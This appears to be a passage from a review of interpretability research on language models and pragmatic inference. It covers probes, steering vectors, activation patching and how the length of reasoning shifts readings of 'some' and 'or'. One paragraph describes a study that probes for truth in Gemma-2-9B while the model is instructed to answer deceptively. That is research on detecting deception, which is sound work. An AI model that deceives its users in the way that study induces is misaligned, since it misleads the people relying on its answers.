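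One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds is to remove that information and see whether the model behaves differently. Belinkov describes a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues that did this for properties such as parts of speech. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction it had found, and repeated the process with new probes. Even when probe accuracy was high, the deletion did not necessarily make word prediction much worse. In an earlier study of subject-verb agreement by Giulianelli and colleagues, however, using a probe to adjust the hidden states improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement, so that probe had found something the model used.

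Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that a probe can read from them. They studied tiny models trained to close brackets in the right order, a task where they knew exactly what the models had to track. A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the direction the probe read did not reduce accuracy. But blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point for a random link. Further tests suggested that the model used depth and distance when setting up these links, so information that seems unused at one point may have been useful at another.

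Larger models show a similar gap. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, to compare the features the probe relied on with those that affected the answer. Only about 12% of the probe's top features were also among those to which the answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When they repeated the test on five different samples, the difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% against 5.9%.

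A model can also use information that a linear probe can barely read. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found hidden states in the middle layers that influenced the answer even though a linear probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks the information or doesn't use it. The model may store it in a form that a linear probe misses, or at a token the researcher didn't examine.

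None of these removal experiments concerns pragmatic inference, but Yao and colleagues intervened on rhetorical questions. They gave Qwen3-32B 400 tweets and asked it to write a follow-up question to each, while adding the Twitter difference-of-means direction to its hidden states. GPT-5.1 rated the questions from 1 (informational) to 10 (rhetorical). The ratings generally rose as the researchers added more of the direction, reaching about 7 at several layers. Adding the direction can therefore change what the model writes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model relies on it to understand someone else's question.

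## Testing whether encoded information reaches the answer

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers can remove that information from the hidden states, add a vector to them, replace them with others, or block them from affecting the answer. Suppose a model's hidden states distinguish the two readings of Mary's remark, yet the model answers "No" when asked whether she thinks the movie is not excellent. An intervention can help show whether the information failed to reach the answer or was never the kind of information the answer depends on.

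### Three kinds of intervention

**Steering** adds a chosen vector to a hidden state while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the direction and α the strength of the push. The model computes its remaining layers from h′ instead of h. For Mary's remark, v could be the average difference between the model's hidden states when the speaker has seen the whole movie and when the speaker has seen ten minutes of it. If "Yes" becomes more probable as α grows, the later layers respond to that direction. But they may not depend on it without the push. A large enough push in almost any direction will also change the output. Researchers therefore compare v with random vectors of the same length and check that the model still writes coherent text.

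**Replacing hidden states**, usually called activation patching, means running the model on a donor text such as "The movie is good but not excellent", saving the hidden state at one layer and token, and copying it into a run on a recipient text such as "The movie is good". If the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the copied state carried enough information to change it. The result means less if the state comes from the last token in one of the final layers, because that state largely contains the answer the model is about to give. A good control is a second recipient text whose answer should stay the same. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies the method to computer code, repeats Heimersheim and Nanda's warning that a successful replacement is evidence of a causal contribution in one set-up but doesn't fully explain how the model works.

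**Blocking attention** removes a route between tokens. Attention weights determine how much information a token's vector takes from each earlier token. The researcher sets some of these weights to zero, for example so the answer can't take information directly from the word "good". If the answer doesn't change, that route wasn't necessary, although the same information may have travelled through another token, such as the full stop. If the answer changes, the blocked tokens supplied necessary information, but that information could concern the answer's format rather than the meaning.

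### Where instructions take effect

Waldis and colleagues combined probes with attention blocking to test whether an instruction changes how a model processes a text or only how it answers. They used five yes/no judgement tasks, none of which involves implicature. The model had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical, contained a stereotype, showed coherent reasoning or fitted common knowledge, or whether the last line of a short story correctly said where an object was. The last task comes from a test of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe.

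The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, the researchers put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four labelled examples. They trained one set of probes to predict the correct label from hidden states averaged over the text being judged (the input tokens), and another to predict it from hidden states averaged over the answer (the output tokens).

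Changing the prompt moved probe accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points at the input tokens and 2.2 points at the output tokens. The researchers then compared probe accuracy with the accuracy of the models' answers across models, tasks and prompts. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that ranges from −1, when two rankings disagree on every pair of cases, to 1, when they agree on every pair. Answer accuracy had a correlation of −0.15 with probe accuracy at the input tokens and 0.62 with probe accuracy at the output tokens. The two probe accuracies were almost uncorrelated with each other (τ = 0.02).

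The negative figure is easy to misread. It compares whole conditions, so it can arise simply because a task that is easy to probe is hard to answer. For individual items, the correlations between probes and answers were positive in every task:

| Task | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Coherent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
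| Theory of mind | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The higher correlations for output tokens may partly come from the answer word itself. When the model has just written "yes", the hidden state at that token partly represents the word "yes", so a probe that only detects the word will match the model's answer. This would explain why agreement was highest in the early layers, where a hidden state contains little besides the word. A fairer comparison would use the hidden state just before the answer.

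The attention experiments don't have this problem. When Waldis and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction, answer accuracy fell by 58 points, from about 66% to about 8%, while probe accuracy fell by 0.8 points at the input tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens. Guessing between "yes" and "no" would give 50%, so the models must have mostly stopped giving valid answers. This is unsurprising, because the instruction told them to say "yes" or "no". The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a loss of information about the task, and they treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

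Their narrower intervention, which is more informative, stopped only the input tokens from attending to the instruction, so the answer could still draw on both. Accuracy fell by just 4 points on average, though it fell by 13 points on grammar and rose by 6 on theory of mind. An ordinary prompt with the text first does much the same thing, because a left-to-right model processes the text before it reaches the instruction. Accuracy with these prompts was still about 63%.

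A further test reversed the answer format, so that the models had to say "no" for acceptable texts and "yes" for unacceptable ones. Their accuracy dropped by up to 20.9 points, but the probes scored nearly as well as before. The reversal is an example of a task demand. The hidden states still contained the information needed for the judgement, but the models were worse at turning it into the required word.

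Probes found more task information in larger models, and the increase was greater at the output tokens than at the input tokens. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), it was 46% at the output tokens and 30% at the input tokens. For OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, the figures were 30% and 20%. Instruction tuning barely changed the probe results at the input tokens, but the tuned models had much more task information at the output tokens than the base models did, and their answers were better.

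If implicature works the same way, rewording the instruction will leave a model's hidden states for "The movie is good" much the same, and the change in its answers will come from a later step. That is plausible for instructions about format. But people's inferences also depend on the question Mary is answering, so some earlier text should change how a listener interprets the remark. The labels in the five tasks don't depend on the question in this way, so the tasks can't show whether models make this adjustment.

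### Recognising what a sender wants

Understanding that someone who shares a finished project wants congratulations rather than criticism is much closer to pragmatic inference. Kwon wrote pairs of messages about 60 objects that people had made. Both messages in a pair end in the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the beginning differs. In one message, the sender wants recognition and says something like "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one." In the other, the sender wants an evaluation and asks the reader to be blunt about the flaws.

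A probe on the hidden state just before the reply could distinguish the two, even in wordings it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B rose from 0.74 at layer 6 to 1.00 at layer 24, while a bag-of-words classifier scored 0.48. The best probes reached 1.00 in all six models tested and 0.99 in the base versions of two of those models, so instruction tuning didn't create the distinction.

The sender of these messages more or less states the preference, so the probe might only be detecting that one message contains a request. In another set, both senders made explicit requests, one for celebration and one for criticism. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in the four models tested, compared with 0.69 for bag-of-words.

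Kwon also tested messages that left the preference unstated. A sender who says that the object is a birthday present for their mother probably wants appreciation, while one who is putting it in a portfolio probably wants scrutiny. Probes identified these inferred preferences with 0.87 to 0.95 accuracy, compared with 0.65 for bag-of-words. The probes could have been detecting warmth, since birthdays are warmer than portfolios, so Kwon wrote warm and neutral messages for each preference. A probe trained on the warm messages scored 0.83 on the neutral ones in Qwen2.5 3B but only 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B. The hidden states seem to contain some information about the inferred preference, though the evidence is less clear than for stated preferences.

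**Default replies.** The study did not ask the models what the sender wanted. It measured ordinary replies, by checking whether they offered unsolicited feedback to senders who wanted recognition. A reply without such an offer counted as honouring the intent. The scoring used a list of typical phrases, which agreed well with the majority judgement of three human raters on 60 replies (κ = 0.74). These are the shares of replies that honoured the wish for recognition:

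| Model | Default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Three of the six models therefore show little gap between what a probe can read and how the model replies. In the other three, the gap depends partly on what counts as a failure. One reply counted as a failure is "That sounds exciting!" followed by an offer of feedback or guidance if needed. A model could represent the sender's pride internally and still add a routine offer of help. Kwon accepts that withholding feedback isn't always the right response.

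An explicit instruction about what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5 3B's score from 65% to 93%, close to the 98% achieved by steering. A vaguer instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the score to 45%. The model could evidently produce the desired reply, and its default score reflects its conversational habits more than an inability to recognise the intent.

The difference-of-means direction at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 3B, where the probe did best, failed to steer the replies. Kwon steered them using the weights of a logistic probe at layer 30, but changed the method and the layer together, so it isn't clear which mattered. At the strength that gave 98%, the added vector was as long as the average hidden state at that layer, and at one and a half times that strength the text became incoherent. The effect held on unseen objects in the two models where Kwon checked (from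 70% to 100% in Qwen2.5 3B and from 53% to 87% in Llama), so it wasn't just a result of picking the best layer for these items.

The comparison with random vectors is less reassuring. Kwon counted, across 24 messages, how many more replies offered feedback when the model was pushed towards "evaluate" than when it was pushed towards "recognise". The learned direction gave a difference of 14 messages in Qwen2.5 3B and 16 in Qwen2.5 7B. It beat all 48 random directions in each model (p = 1/49, or about 0.02), but only by one message, since the largest random differences were 13 and 15. When Qwen2.5 3B wrote replies of up to 100 tokens, the learned direction's difference shrank to 4, well below the random maximum of 12. In Llama, however, the learned direction was clearly ahead only in the longer replies (7 against a random maximum of 3).

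Steering towards recognition also reduced feedback to senders who had asked for criticism. The share who received it fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model, from 80% to 12% in the other, and from 68% to 42% in Llama. The vector may simply suppress feedback, but the drop would also fit a change in represented intent, since a model made to represent every sender as wanting recognition should stop criticising. Kwon argues against suppression because the vector is almost perpendicular to a direction that separates replies with feedback from replies without it (cosines of 0.09 to 0.13). However, two quite different directions can have the same effect on a reply. Asking the steered model what the sender wanted could help distinguish the explanations, because its answer should change if the vector changes the represented intent.

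In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there produced 67% honouring, barely above the default 65%. Steering at layer 28 produced 100%. Kwon concludes that the model represents the intent several layers before using it. This lag is much less clear in Llama. At layer 10, where the probe scored 0.99, steering had already raised honouring from 57% to 77%, although the confidence intervals overlapped. By layer 14 it was 83%. Kwon also notes that probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for information that models use normally, and that the study has no such case for comparison. The lag could therefore appear whether or not a model fails to use the intent.

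Kwon reports several null results. Switching off late attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention within a layer) one at a time never changed more than one reply in sixteen, and switching off an early head as a control had just as much effect. Kwon also ran a preregistered test of whether the angle between the intent direction and the output explains why some models act on the intent and others don't, but the result was inconclusive.

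The most important null result for pragmatics comes from a third set of messages, about a difficulty the sender was facing. The context implied whether the sender wanted support or help, but no message stated it. Probes scored 0.71 to 0.86 across the six models, against 0.57 for bag-of-words. But in the two models where Kwon compared steering with random directions, the learned direction produced differences of 6 and 11 messages, while the random ones reached 19 and 16. The successful steering experiments used preferences that senders had stated. The study provides good evidence that a probe can read preferences a model has to infer, but no comparable evidence that those preferences control the reply.

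### Steering scalar implicature

Cho applied the idea of steering directly to scalar implicature, using 121 word pairs and four models (LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo). Cho joined the extracted hidden states into one long vector per sentence and only then added the steering vector, so the models never processed the altered vectors, unlike in Kwon's experiments. The reading still counted as pragmatic if the vector for "The movie is good" was closer in direction to the vector for the "not excellent" version than to the one for the "excellent" version.

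Before steering, few sentences met this criterion. Steering all of them equally made most of them "pragmatic". Cho then divided the word pairs into five groups, from A (people draw the inference most readily) to E (least readily), and steered the groups nearer A more strongly. The rates of pragmatic readings followed the human order, which Cho takes as evidence that the hidden states encode graded sensitivity to implicature.

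A little geometry shows why the first result was almost guaranteed. Let a, p and l be the vectors for "The movie is good", "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent". The steering direction is v = p − l, and the altered vector is a′ = a + αv. If p and l have the same length r, then

cos(a′, p) − cos(a′, l) = (a · v + α‖v‖²) / (r‖a′‖).

The reading counts as pragmatic when this difference is positive. Since ‖v‖² is always positive, a large enough α makes it so, and the switch happens at

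α* = −(a · v) / ‖v‖².

For example, if l = (5, 0), p = (3, 4) and a = (4, 1), then a has a cosine of 0.97 with l and 0.78 with p, so the original reading counts as literal. The direction v is (−2, 4), and the reading switches at α* = 0.2. With α = 0.5, a′ is (3, 3), which has a cosine of 0.71 with l and 0.99 with p, so the reading now counts as pragmatic.

The calculation doesn't use the meaning of a, so the same procedure would make a sentence about train times "imply" that the movie is not excellent. It also works when p and l have different lengths. The quantity a′ · (p/‖p‖ − l/‖l‖) decides the comparison, and each unit of α adds (‖p‖ + ‖l‖)(1 − cos θ) to it, where θ is the angle between p and l. That amount is positive unless p and l point in the same direction.

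The argument is exact if each item has its own v, but the paper is unclear about whether it does. It defines the direction as the difference between an item's two sentences, estimated from three examples per word pair, but also says that all inputs share a single vector. If the vector is shared, a strong enough push is certain to switch an item only if that item's own difference points at least partly in the same direction. Most items' differences probably do, because in nearly every item the pragmatic sentence negates a strong word and the literal sentence asserts it. The result would then show that negation changes hidden states similarly across items, which is a finding about negation rather than implicature.

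The second result depends on the strengths Cho chose. The paper also reports the changes for each group when every item received the same push. These are the increases in pragmatic readings, in percentage points, for two of the models:

| Group | LLaMA3, equal push | LLaMA3, graded push | OLMo, equal push | OLMo, graded push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| B | 92 | 79 | 94 | 92 |
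| C | 81 | 30 | 92 | 69 |
| D | 91 | 4 | 97 | 22 |
| E | 94 | 0.1 | 98 | 0.5 |

When every group gets an equal push, the increases no longer follow the human order. In all four models, group E increased more than group A, even though people rarely draw the inference for the pairs in group E. The increase gets smaller from A to E only when the push does too. "Good" and "excellent" are in group C, so Mary's sentence received a medium push and the group shows a medium increase.

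Cho also reports that an item's tendency towards a pragmatic reading before steering correlated with its tendency after graded steering (0.27 to 0.39) but not after equal steering (close to zero). Some of this follows from the design. Weak steering leaves an item's tendency nearly unchanged, and with no steering the correlation would be perfect. The equal steering was strong enough to make almost every item pragmatic, which left little variation to correlate.

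The graded rates mostly reflect the human groups, so a correlation between those rates and the baseline, unsteered rates might still mean that the unsteered vectors already follow the human order to some extent. Comparing the unsteered similarities with the human rates for each pair would test this directly. A researcher could also calculate α* for each item and check whether pairs with stronger human inferences need less steering. If each item has its own v, this threshold depends only on the three original vectors, so steering adds no information beyond what a researcher could calculate from them.

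The graded result shows that the similarity measure changes gradually as the vector is added more strongly, and that items switch at different strengths. It doesn't show that a model has learned which words invite an implicature, because the human data supplied that information. It also doesn't show whether anything in the vectors affects an answer. Cho acknowledges that vector similarity may not reflect the interpretations users would get. To test whether the vector affects answers, a researcher could add it while the model is processing Mary's remark, let the model finish the computation, and then ask what she meant.

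### Replacing hidden states in related tasks

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, came closer to such a test, though not with implicature. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with an unstated prerequisite. For example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Each scenario also has a version in which the prerequisite no longer applies and another that states it outright.

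Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B did almost equally well on the original scenarios, answering 76.2% and 76.5% correctly. When the text stated the prerequisite, they scored 94.4% and 94.1%. A probe distinguished the original scenarios from those without the prerequisite with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen and 88.0% in GPT-OSS. These accuracies may partly reflect differences in wording, since the GPT-OSS probe already scored at least 85% at layer 4.

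Li and colleagues then took the hidden state at the last token of the version with the stated prerequisite and copied it into the original scenario. They measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting wrong one. In Qwen, this difference rose from 1.40 to 7.78. In the scenarios without the prerequisite, where the copied state shouldn't have much effect, it changed by only −0.84. This small change makes it less likely that the copied state just carried over a finished answer. In GPT-OSS, the difference barely changed, from 0.49 to 0.42.

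The replacement therefore separated two models whose answers and probe scores looked much alike. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-OSS contains the information but doesn't use it in the decision. The null result doesn't fully support this. GPT-OSS answers correctly 94% of the time when the text states the prerequisite, so it can use the information by some route. The researchers replaced only one token at one layer, and the model may draw on the added sentence at other tokens or in later layers. They acknowledge that replacing several layers might work where replacing one failed.

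A better-known gap between probes and answers appears in causal reasoning. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In every model, probes recovered the answer that followed from the premises with at least 96.9% accuracy, while the model's yes/no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that question format was partly confounded with the labels, so the size of the gap is somewhat uncertain.

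Their interventions gave mixed results. Changing a hidden state along a single direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. They also took the 42 questions that Qwen2.5 7B had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token of layer 27 with one from a matching common-sense question. The model then answered 24 of the 42 (57.1%) correctly. But the model has only 28 layers, so the replacement state may have carried little more than the other question's answer. If those answers were unrelated to the correct ones, about half of the 42 would have become correct by chance.

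The comparison of answer formats is more convincing. Qwen2.5 7B scored 98.8% when it chose between two causal directions labelled A and B, compared with 26.3% on the ordinary yes/no question. The information did reach the answer when the format was suitable. Ding and Zhang seem to have found a problem with one kind of question more than a general inability to express what the hidden states contain. The question format might also explain a literal answer about Mary's remark, but the question about her remark, unlike the causal questions, has no correct answer that follows from the premises.

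### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have probed a model's hidden states and prompted the same model about the same implicature items. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) used two methods on the same adjectives, but to study word meaning. They tested, for example, whether a model places "warm" on the temperature scale, first by comparing hidden states and then by having the model complete phrases such as "warm, if not …". The hidden states always scored higher, but the two scores aren't comparable, because the first reflects how highly the correct scale ranks among all the scales and the second is the share of phrases for which at least one of the model's five most likely words fits. To study scalar diversity, Lin and colleagues relied on the models' judgements. Models with rich information about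 the adjectives still reproduced the human pattern poorly.

Cho's two papers contain most of what the missing experiment needs. Both test Qwen2, and the 60 word pairs in the comparison of evaluation methods are among the 121 in the steering paper. But the first paper reports answers to prompts and string probabilities, while the second reports vector similarities, so a reader can't tell whether Qwen2 gives pragmatic answers for the same pairs that look pragmatic in its hidden states. If it does, the next step would be to replace the hidden states for "good" with those from a context that rules out the implicature, such as one in which Mary has seen only ten minutes of the movie, and check whether the pragmatic answers disappear.

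## How reasoning before the answer changes the reading

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before it answers, and users can often control the trace's length. The same model may therefore give one answer about Mary's remark with reasoning turned off and a different one after a thousand tokens of reasoning, so there is no single prompted judgement to compare with its string probabilities or hidden states.

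Kou and colleagues tested 40 open and 7 closed reasoning models on the same questions, varying only how much each model reasoned. For "some" and "or", more reasoning usually made the answers more literal.

### Changing only the amount of thinking

The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3, which has a built-in switch for thinking. With thinking off, the prompt contains an empty thinking block and the model answers immediately. With natural thinking, the model generates until it stops by itself or reaches 8,192 tokens. Intermediate runs cut the thinking off at fixed budgets of 64 to 2,048 tokens. GPT-5 has effort levels instead of a switch, so its comparison is between the lowest and highest levels.

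Their main measure is the share of pragmatic answers. If rᵢ is the share of valid answers to item i that take the pragmatic reading, then over N items

R = (1/N) Σ rᵢ,

and the effect of thinking is R with natural thinking minus R with thinking off. The second measure doesn't need a written answer. The researchers supply the start of the answer after the trace and compare the probabilities of the two options:

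L = log [P(pragmatic | x, y) / P(literal | x, y)],

where x is the question and y the trace. These are log-odds, as in the corrections for yes-bias, and at −1 the literal option is about 2.7 times as probable. This is still a prompted judgement, but the context now includes whatever the model has written in its trace.

These are the changes that thinking produced, in percentage points. The last column shows accuracy, because indirect answers like Barb's have a right interpretation.

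| Model | "some" | "or" | Scales such as "good" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 | +2.5 |

The Qwen3 figures for "some" and "or" come from only about 30 items per word, but the drops also appeared with 300. They were 37.7 points for each word in Qwen3-8B, and 55.6 points for "some" and 52.7 for "or" in Qwen3-32B. Of the 40 open models, 30 became reliably more literal on at least one of the two words, four became less literal, five showed no clear change, and one shifted only in the yes/no format.

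On scales like the one in Mary's "good", Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic answer 4.9% of the time without thinking and 10.4% with it. Both rates are well below the average of about 39% that Ronai and Xiang found in people, though they tested a different set of pairs. Thinking therefore brings this model slightly closer to people on "good", but further from them on "some".

The gains on indirect answers in the table are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Larger datasets give better evidence. Qwen3-8B gained 17.5 points on Circa, a collection of indirect replies to yes/no questions, and 10.7 points on metaphors. None of the 14 models tested on Circa got significantly worse.

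Thinking doesn't help with every inference about other people, however. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models did not consistently beat other models on theory-of-mind tests, and that they improved markedly when the answer options were removed. In the tests by Kou and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gained 22.2 points on presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. But Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that thinking raised the same model's accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% while lowering it on true claims from 76.8% to 69.8%. Part of the gain on false claims probably came from the model disagreeing more often.

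The exceptions to the literal shift are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash also became 16.9 points more pragmatic on "some", but the researchers tested the two DeepSeek-V4 models only with yes/no questions, so a stronger lean towards "Yes" could explain the rise. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of pragmatic answers to questions about "some", "or" and similar logical words rose with the yes/no question, largely because of yes-bias, but fell by 9.7 points when the model had to choose among three logical relations.

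### Cutting the reasoning short

As the thinking budget grows, answers can become more pragmatic before they become more literal. With 128 tokens of thinking, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate for "some" was 37.2 points above its rate without thinking. The difference fell to 5.1 points with 512 tokens, and with 1,024 the rate was 21.8 points below. For "or", the early rise was only 4.0 points.

When the budget ran out, the researchers added a phrase telling the model that time was limited, which might itself encourage a quick, conversational interpretation. A second test avoids this phrase. It lets the model finish its trace, then goes back and cuts that same trace after the first 32 tokens, the first 64 and so on. At each cut, the researchers close the thinking block and make the model answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) gives a general form of the method, which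 it traces to Lanham and colleagues (2023). If C is the question, R₁ to Rₙ are the reasoning steps and P is the start of the answer, the model receives

C R₁ R₂ … Rᵢ P

and produces an intermediate answer Aᵢ. Repeating this for every i shows how the answer changes along the trace.

In Qwen3-8B, the pragmatic rate for "some" was 35.8% with an empty trace, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. The early rise therefore doesn't depend on the phrase about time. The rate for "or" followed the same pattern, with an early rise of 16.9 points. But Qwen3-32B showed no early rise. Its rate for "some" had fallen by 17.2 points after 128 tokens and by 56.7 points at the end.

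Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel" because the model seems to consider the pragmatic reading before rejecting it. They warn that cutting a trace intervenes on the text rather than revealing a hidden interpretation. One of their examples asks whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. The trace argues for "Yes", begins to reconsider, and is cut just after "maybe the answer is No". The model then answers "Yes", but because it had to give some answer, this doesn't show that it had settled on one.

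In mathematics, such forced answers can be unstable. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, cut traces from two models, one of them Qwen3-8B, and asked for the answer in two wordings. When the cut fell in the first tenth of a trace, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time, compared with 16% in the final third. According to *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given a written chain of reasoning also tends to follow any answer stated in it instead of retracing the steps. A provisional "so the answer is Yes" could therefore produce a pragmatic answer at one cut but not at another a few sentences later.

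In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", at least one early cut gave a pragmatic answer and the final answer was literal. This could partly reflect chance, because each trace had up to eight cuts. If each cut had an independent 15% chance of giving a pragmatic answer, 73% of traces with eight cuts would contain at least one. Answers from the same trace aren't independent, so chance would produce fewer such traces in practice, but the average curve is still better evidence of an early pragmatic phase than the 67.4% figure.

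The two measures can disagree even at the same cut. For scales such as "good", Phi-4-reasoning's written answers became much more pragmatic after 32 tokens, while its average log-odds hardly moved, from −1.08 to −1.00. Other models often failed to give a valid answer after a cut. Qwen3.5-9B seemed to show the full rise and fall on "some", but only 637 of its traces were kept and 1,163 had to be discarded.

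### Why "some" becomes literal

The linguist Stephen Levinson proposed that listeners infer "not all" from "some" by default and cancel the inference if there is evidence against it. On a rival account, associated with Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, every implicature takes effort. Experiments with people offer some support for the second view. Adults who reject "Some elephants are mammals" take longer to respond than those who accept it, and adults are less likely to reject it under time pressure. Later studies found, however, that the inference can be immediate in the right context.

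If implicatures need effort and thinking tokens supply it, more thinking should produce more implicatures. Kou and colleagues found that it produced fewer for "some" and "or", and conclude that the default account fits better. On that account, the pragmatic reading should be strongest before any thinking. Qwen3-32B fits this well, since it starts out pragmatic on most items and becomes steadily more literal. The fit is weaker for Qwen3-8B, which gave more pragmatic answers after 128 tokens than after none. A little reasoning may have helped it to find the implicature, and further reasoning then led it to reject the inference.

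A model's default reading, meaning the one it gives without thinking, also depends on training. In the OLMo-3 family, the base model chose the pragmatic reading of "some" 75.6% of the time without thinking. After training on reasoning traces, the rate fell to 39.7%. In Tülu-3, the drop came at a different stage, when developers trained the model on preferences between replies. The researchers don't claim that this default works like a default in people.

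Another explanation is that thinking leads a model to treat the question as a logic problem. "Some" and "or" have textbook definitions in logic, under which "some" is compatible with "all". "Good" has no such definition, which could explain why thinking doesn't make models read it more literally. This explanation is compatible with cancellation, since the model could cancel the inference by applying the textbook definition.

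An experiment that changed the start of the trace supports this idea. When Qwen3.5-9B's thinking was made to start with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its pragmatic rate for "some" rose from 1.3% to 44.9%. The rate was 5.1% with a sentence of the same length about checking what the words strictly entail, and 11.5% with a neutral one. In Qwen3-8B, though, the rates were nearly the same with the sentence about intent (12.8%) and the one about entailment (9.0%).

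In gpt-oss-120b, the one model that made good use of information about what the speaker knew, the gap between scenarios with fully and partly informed speakers narrowed from 84.0 points at low reasoning effort to 62.5 at high effort. If more reasoning made the model act more like a sensible listener, the gap should have widened, because such a listener would cancel the inference mainly when the speaker doesn't know the full facts. Here too, the model appears to be applying a definition more than reasoning about the speaker.

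Question wording also explains some of the shift. When the researchers reworded the question for Qwen3-8B so that "No" became the pragmatic answer, thinking raised its pragmatic rate by 22.7 points. Thinking had made "No" more common under both wordings, so part of the original drop came from a tendency to answer "No". The three-option format removes this problem, and the pragmatic rate for "some" still fell by 34.0 points. But the question in that format is about logical consequence, so the literal answer is correct.

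The better evidence comes from models that became more literal under both yes/no wordings, because a preference for one answer word can't explain that. With the reworded question, the pragmatic rate fell by 31.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 11.7 points for "some" in gpt-oss-20b. Wording also affects how pragmatic a model looks before it starts thinking. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) presents ImplicatureX, a benchmark that asks whether an implied belief is true. On it, Qwen3-8B recognised all the scalar implicatures with thinking off and 65.2% with natural thinking.

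### Answering from the early trace

If the pragmatic reading appears early and then disappears, a system could use the early answer. Kou and colleagues tried this for questions about what the speaker of a "some" or "or" sentence believes, taking the answer after 128 tokens of thinking and keeping the final answer for all other questions. On new sentence templates, Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate rose from 1.2% to 20.5%, and that of a DeepSeek model built on the same base rose from 2.2% to 8.1%.

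Accuracy on literal questions stayed the same, but only because the method isn't applied to them. The researchers decided in advance which kind of question should get the early answer, so the models didn't have to work out when an implicature was appropriate. The method would probably do less for Qwen3-32B, whose answers are already more literal after 128 tokens of thinking than with none. The researchers describe the method as exploratory, since they chose its settings after two earlier rounds. Four preregistered remedies failed to meet their targets.

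An instruction tailored to the task raised the overall score by 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the early answer, but it barely changed the answers about "some" and "or".

### Comparing a final answer with an earlier measurement

Qwen3-8B gives the pragmatic answer to 38.8% of "some" items with thinking off, but to about 1% after natural thinking. This difference could be mistaken for a gap between the model's hidden states and its answers. Suppose a probe classified 40% of the items as pragmatic from the hidden states at the end of the question. Compared only with the answers after thinking, that result would suggest that the model represents the implicature but can't report it, even though the model gives the pragmatic answer almost as often with thinking off.

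The same problem affects string probability. If a researcher scores "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" directly after the speaker's sentence, the fair comparison is with an answer given without reasoning. Scoring the sentence after the reasoning trace would take both measurements at the same point, but if "not all" has just appeared in the trace, those words could become more probable regardless of the model's conclusion.

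An answer without thinking isn't a perfect reference either. Qwen3-8B's pragmatic rate for "some" differed by 11.5 points between two ways of leaving the thinking block empty, although much of that may be chance because there were so few items. Many other models have no switch for turning thinking off, so the researchers had to force an empty block, which those models weren't trained on.

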